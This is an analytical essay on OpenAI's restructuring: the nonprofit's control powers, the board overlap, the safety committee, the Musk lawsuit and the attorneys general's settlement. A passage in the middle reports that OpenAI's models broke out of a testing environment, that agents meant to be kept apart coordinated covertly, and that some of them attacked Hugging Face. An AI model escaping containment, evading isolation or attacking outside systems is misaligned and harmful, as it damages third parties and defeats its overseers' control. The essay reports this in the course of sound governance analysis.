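Lovely reported that the nonprofit had "sole authority to appoint and remove" directors, but in the memorandum "sole" applies only to appointments. The PBC's charter also lets a two-thirds vote of shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, as Not For Private Gain's statement explains. At first, shareholders were unlikely to remove directors against the nonprofit's wishes. The nonprofit held 26 percent of the shares, so if each share carries one vote, about 90 percent of the other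 votes would have to go against it.

A larger weakness is that the nonprofit's board can choose to give up the Class N shares. The attorneys general would get notice, but the memorandum gives them no veto, so they would have to persuade the board or go to court to stop it.

The rule on safety decisions is the most valuable of the gains, but its effect depends heavily on how broadly OpenAI interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not expressly cover matters such as lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. The committee's powers rest partly on a September 2024 board resolution and a contract with the PBC, neither of which OpenAI had made public by September 2026.

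The nonprofit got better access to technology than Lovely's comparison with commercial partners implied. If the nonprofit and the PBC disagree about what technology the nonprofit reasonably needs, its board decides. But the nonprofit no longer has a reserved right to govern AGI. Microsoft's old contract also excluded AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, that exclusion is gone, but Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods still end when AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first.

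Lovely called the result "a relative win on governance" compared with the previous proposal. Markov told him it was better than expected. Hedley called the rule on safety decisions and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings". In November, Hedley and Whitmer signed the group's statement that the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's mission but still a substantial improvement on the first plan.

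### Two boards with the same people

In October 2025 all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Hedley told Obsolete that this overlap badly undermined the nonprofit's power to hire and fire, because the directors would be supervising themselves. If they were loyal mainly to the PBC, the power would chiefly protect them from other shareholders. It may have begun as that kind of protection, since the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off Musk.

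OpenAI defends the overlap in *Our structure*, saying that shared directors keep the mission and commercial success moving together and "avoid fragmented governance". Markov gave Lovely a better defense, that a person who sits on both boards still owes the nonprofit a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. In practice, though, outsiders would struggle to prove which duty a director had in mind when voting. The nonprofit's warrant makes this harder because it rewards rapid growth, giving even a director loyal to the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed.

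California also required most of the PBC's directors to be independent. Lovely counted four of the eight as arguably not independent: Altman, who is an employee, and Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its growth. On that count, only four directors would be independent, which is not a majority. He also wrote that the PBC had determined that all four were independent, but this was a mistake, because OpenAI did not count Altman as independent. The dispute is about the other three, and the memorandum lets the PBC's board decide whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgement.

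By that measure the board has become less independent. Larry Summers, one of the four directors without such ties on Lovely's count, has left. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both run companies that OpenAI presents on its website as customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Six of the nine people on the PBC's board now have ties of the kind Lovely counted. Being a customer is a weaker conflict than owning shares, since a bank mainly wants a cheap and reliable product, but OpenAI could easily have found directors with neither conflict.

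Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. He does not sit on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the settlement's first year, counts eleven directors of the nonprofit, all of whom except Christiano and Kolter also sit on the PBC's board. It accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second separate director, about six weeks before the deadline. Under California's wording, "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant already in office in October 2025, one of the directors from that time should have left the PBC's board. Delaware asked only for two separate directors, which the nonprofit now has.

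Christiano is hard to dismiss as an OpenAI loyalist. When he announced that he was joining the board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

### How the powers have worked

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the safety committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the reasons and dates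 remain unknown, so the committee may have made some of these requests before the settlement.

A harder test of nonprofit control came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the model test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". They resumed testing on 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server.

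The power to halt releases was of little use here because the problem arose before release. But the committee also oversees safety practices in model development, so it had the authority to step in if it knew about the problem. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee was told. OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing the investigation. California's attorney general has sued both the nonprofit and the PBC over the attack, in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

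The committee consists of part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help them supervise the PBC. The nonprofit had hired people to give money away, but it had no chief executive. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is a fair description of who does the daily work, but it is odd coming from Taylor, because he chairs a board whose committee can overrule the PBC on safety.

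The mission has not changed since the settlement. The OpenAI Foundation states it as "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which matches the nonprofit's founding document. This short version omits the word "safe", which the old company's operating agreement used to describe AGI, though Delaware's attorney general interprets the mission as including safe development. A more important difference appears in OpenAI's own paraphrasing. In the letter of 15 May 2025, its lawyers gave the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". That wording would require OpenAI to build AGI, while the Foundation's wording would allow it to stop and help another developer, as the Charter promises.

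O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 without deciding when to go ahead. A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the right to appoint directors comes with the Class N shares, and the PBC cannot issue more of those without the nonprofit's approval. But selling new ordinary shares would shrink the nonprofit's percentage stake and make it easier for shareholders to remove the directors it appoints. If its stake fell to 10 percent, removal would take about 74 percent of the other shareholders' votes, compared with 90 percent in October 2025. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing.

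## Who could enforce the charity's purpose

A charity has no shareholders who can sue directors for neglecting its purpose, and OpenAI's intended beneficiary, "all of humanity," cannot sue as a group. American law therefore leaves most enforcement to state attorneys general, though a few others, such as fellow trustees and sometimes donors, can also go to court. Opponents of OpenAI's restructuring tried both the attorneys general and the courts, but neither route produced a ruling on whether the restructuring was lawful.

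### The rule on changing a purpose

Lovely's legal argument in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* comes largely from Michael Dorff. Dorff told him that a charity may change its purpose only when the original one is defunct. The March of Dimes, founded to fight polio, could lawfully take up a new mission because polio had nearly disappeared. OpenAI's purpose of making AI safe and beneficial is not defunct. Rose Chan Loui told Obsolete that OpenAI would have to justify a change of purpose in court.

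The rule is well established, but it was much less clear that it applied. OpenAI never asked to change its purpose. It said the mission needed far more capital than the old structure could attract, and at trial in 2026 its lawyers argued that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. On that view, the directors had only chosen a new means to the same end. Courts usually give directors wide leeway over means under the business judgment rule, but not when the directors have a conflict of interest. Dorff warned that directors who put their own interests first could be personally liable for whatever the charity lost.

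Even Chan Loui, who called the plan an abandonment of the original purpose, added that it might instead be "a big stretch", and a stretch may be lawful. By October 2025, Lovely was instead saying that the law required OpenAI to show that the restructuring would advance its mission better than the existing structure did. That is a sensible test of whether directors have done their duty, but it is not Dorff's rule about defunct purposes. Lovely also presented it as more settled than it was, since the transaction had no close precedent.

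Not For Private Gain answered the argument about capital in its April 2025 letter. Its members accepted that competitive advantage might be relevant but denied that it was sufficient. The argument works only if humanity is better off when OpenAI builds AGI before its competitors do, and they thought OpenAI's record of rushed safety tests and broken promises made that hard to believe. They also quoted Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that "[t]he true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well. This is a good answer, but it would have required a judge to compare OpenAI's effect on the world with its rivals', which few judges would want to do.

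### What the judge wrote in March 2025

Musk sued in August 2024 and later asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the restructuring until a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 4 March 2025, but offered a fast trial on the claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by breaking binding terms on which Musk had given his money.

Lovely argued that reporters were wrong to treat this as a defeat for Musk. In his account, the judge's doubts were about standing, and she "essentially writes that if Musk clearly had standing, the injunction would be justified". A former OpenAI employee told him that, with standing, Musk's chances of winning were "definitely over 75%". A pseudonymous critic, who was not a lawyer, replied that the judge had accepted Musk's standing for the time being and instead doubted whether a charitable trust existed.

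The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) shows that the critic was right. In footnote 11, the judge found Musk's standing "sufficient as a settlor" (the person who creates a trust) and refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing. She called "the threshold question of whether a charitable trust was created" a "toss-up". Musk had no contract or gift agreement, only emails. Some supported him, but others suggested that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

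The passage Lovely quoted as the key to the ruling begins "if a trust was created". A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction must consider the claimant's chance of winning, the risk of irreparable harm, the balance of fairness between the parties, and the public interest. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the last three depended on the first. So she was saying that if OpenAI had made a binding promise, it would be fair to hold it to that promise until trial, but not that the restructuring would be unlawful without such a promise.

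Lovely's mistake is understandable, because the two questions are connected. If there was no trust, Musk was not a settlor and had nothing to enforce. Lovely also described the "toss-up" correctly before treating it as a question of standing. One sentence in the order partly supports his reading, since the judge agreed that using "the public's money" to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm". NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025) reports a middle view from Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School, who understood the judge to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence.

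The error affects what Lovely concluded about the attorneys general. He wrote that the judge had "repeatedly emphasized" their standing and had given them "judicial validation". But she discussed the attorney general's right to sue only in connection with a separate self-dealing claim under a California statute, and she never addressed Delaware's powers. The attorneys general did have a stronger position than Musk, but this was because they could rely on the charitable purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and would not have needed to prove that Musk's emails created a trust. Lovely still described lack of standing as the obstacle in October 2025, when he wrote that the judge could have blocked the restructuring "if Musk had standing".

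### A verdict about dates

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had standing to sue, and explained why in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that California followed the 2012 version of an influential summary of American trust law, which allowed settlors to sue to enforce a charitable trust, rather than the 1959 version, which did not. She cited the case of a donor who had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA and was allowed to sue when the university failed to fill it properly. She also held that Musk could sue even though he had given his roughly $38 million through intermediaries.

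She left several disputes for trial, including whether Musk had reasonably relied on Altman's and Brockman's assurances and whether Microsoft had known of the alleged breach. The trust claim depended mainly on whether Musk had attached terms to his gifts, because a gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. OpenAI argued at trial that his donations were not specific enough to create a trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

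Whether Musk had sued in time decided the case. His fraud claim was too late if he had discovered the alleged deception, or should have, before August 2021. Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the capped-profit company in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019, and in 2020 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that he had learned the full extent of the alleged deception only in 2023. No evidence showed that Altman had told him OpenAI was moving substantially all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Musk's evidence also included Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him".

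Shortly before the trial, Musk changed his request, asking that the defendants hand over their gains to the nonprofit instead of to him. OpenAI (2026) objected that this amounted to suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already ruled he could not do. Even with standing as a donor, Musk could try to enforce the terms of his own gift but could not act as the charity's general guardian.

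On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found unanimously, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the advisory finding and dismissed the claims, DW reported. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, not whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had broken it. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, had compared OpenAI at trial to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. In the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, he said he believed he would have won on that claim.

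Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That will be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge said there was so much evidence for this one that she "was prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Even if he won, there would probably be another trial before anyone ruled on the trust. The verdict also depended on what Musk knew and when, so it has little bearing on a case that an attorney general might bring.

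### Critics with different demands

Of these campaigns, only Musk's reached a jury, but most of OpenAI's critics were not working for him and did not want the same things.

A coalition of California nonprofits began organising around the turn of 2025 and grew to more than 50 organisations. Its members, many of which worked on poverty, health or community development, wanted the state to investigate, establish the fair market value of the charity's assets, and make sure the nonprofit became independent of the company. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, was most worried that billions of dollars would pass from a charity into private hands.

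Not For Private Gain opposed the transfer of control at any price. The signatories of its letter asked the attorneys general to stop the transfer and, if the board proved unfit, to remove directors and appoint an independent body to oversee the board. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, all Nobel laureates. The two campaigns could support each other in public, but a large enough payment would have satisfied much of what the first campaign asked for and none of what Not For Private Gain asked for.

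Twelve former employees made a third argument in a court brief that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed for them in April 2025 in support of Musk's challenge. They said OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit people who might otherwise have worked elsewhere, so removing it would betray them. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in a sworn declaration, calling the Charter "a smokescreen" that attracted idealists and did nothing to check the company. His declaration is strong testimony against OpenAI's good faith. But it also weakens the argument that the old structure protected the public, because the public loses little if the Charter never constrained the company.

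Encode supported Musk in court and helped write the open letter. Meta, one of OpenAI's largest competitors, also supported Musk's challenge, which made it easier for OpenAI to portray the opposition as commercially motivated.

OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025 over what it called a "relentless campaign" of harassment. Later that year it subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofit critics in the case, asking about their links to him. Encode denied that Musk was behind its work. OpenAI had some reason to ask who was paying for briefs in a lawsuit against it, but the open letter is poor evidence of coordination. Its signatories asked for action separate from Musk's case, and Hinton said he was glad of an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk".

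### The advisory commission

OpenAI also tried to win over the nonprofit world. In April 2025 it set up a commission to advise on how its nonprofit should spend its future wealth, especially in California. Daniel Zingale, who had advised two of the state's governors, convened it. The members included Dolores Huerta, the labour leader, and Robert Ross, who had run a large health foundation in California. None of the members had clear experience in governing AI.

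A former employee and Aguilar both described OpenAI's offer to Lovely as "pandering". The former employee said it felt "like a bribe to California", and Aguilar was reminded of the banks that responded to the 2008 crash by offering lessons in financial literacy. The choice of members suggests that OpenAI had California's state government in mind. But the commission was less compliant than its critics expected. In its July 2025 report, it recommended that the nonprofit keep control because the technology was too consequential for a corporation to govern alone. OpenAI had already promised this by then, so the advice required little change from OpenAI. Even good advice on spending the money could not answer the legal objection, which was about whether OpenAI was entitled to restructure.

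### The attorneys general's review

Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, set out her approach in a brief to Musk's court in December 2024. She would ask four things:

- whether the restructuring would destroy or impair the charitable purpose of OpenAI's assets;
- whether the new company would keep to that purpose;
- whether the directors were meeting their fiduciary duties;
- whether, if Delaware's "entire fairness" test applied, both the price and the process for setting it were fair.

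She took no side on the injunction. She wrote that if OpenAI failed, she would request changes to the terms or, if necessary, go to court. She had therefore named a negotiated outcome as an option almost a year before it happened.

In April 2025, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refused to grant Musk "relator status", permission to sue in the name of the state. Obsolete reported that the office noted Musk's apparent personal and financial interest in OpenAI's assets through his own AI company. Musk needed the permission to revive his self-dealing claim, because the judge had ruled that he could not bring it as a former member of OpenAI. Lovely pointed out that both attorneys general are Democrats and that Musk was politically toxic in their party. That may have made the refusal easier, but few officials of any party would let a company's competitor act for the public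 against it.

In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote jointly to OpenAI's board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. They called the recent deaths "unacceptable" and said safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission". This was a broad reading of the purpose, since most of the argument over the restructuring had been about a future AGI and the officials were applying the same legal duty to a product already on sale. On 27 October OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT treats users in a mental health crisis. The next day both officials said they would not object to the restructuring if OpenAI met their conditions, and reserved the right to go to court if it did not.

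### Politics or law

Lovely ended his series by asking whether this had been a political question all along. The legal experts he spoke to had repeatedly told him that the law was against OpenAI, but the decision lay with two elected officials. OpenAI had become one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and its lobbyists were well connected in California. The legislature had offered little resistance. In February 2025 the Assembly member Diane Papan introduced a bill that would have blocked the conversion, but in April it was changed without explanation into a bill about aircraft liens.

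*The Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI executives were discussing a move out of California if the state stood in their way. On the day of the settlement, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued". *Obsolete* found this at odds with the *Journal*'s report. Both can be true, since executives may discuss a move that their chief executive then rules out. But such an assurance also reminds an official that the company could leave. Bonta's announcement is better evidence for Lovely. It listed OpenAI's commitment to remain in California among the concessions Bonta had secured, next to the protection of charitable assets and the priority of safety. Where a company has its offices matters a great deal to a state's economy but has nothing to do with whether AGI benefits humanity.

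The rest of what the officials obtained fits a legal explanation at least as well. Jennings's second and third tests concerned the company's purpose and the directors' duties, and the rules on safety decisions address both. A lawsuit would have been risky because the attorneys general would have had to win on an untested point against directors who claimed to be serving the same mission by other means. It would also have been slow. Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's full case would not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. A loss would have left the public with no conditions, whereas the settlement gave the attorneys general written promises they can enforce.

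This explains why the attorneys general settled, but not why they accepted these terms. OpenAI was in a hurry because of its investors' refund deadlines, while the attorneys general had no deadline. They could have used the delay to ask for more, such as a larger stake for the nonprofit or a nonprofit board most of whose members did not also sit on the company's board. The negotiations were private, so they may have tried.

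Lovely was right that the outcome depended on two politicians, but the law gives them that discretion, and they can bargain with it without ignoring the law. His narrower point, that OpenAI never had to prove in court that the restructuring served its mission, is stronger. When the officials decided not to object, they made a conditional promise not to sue, which left that question undecided.
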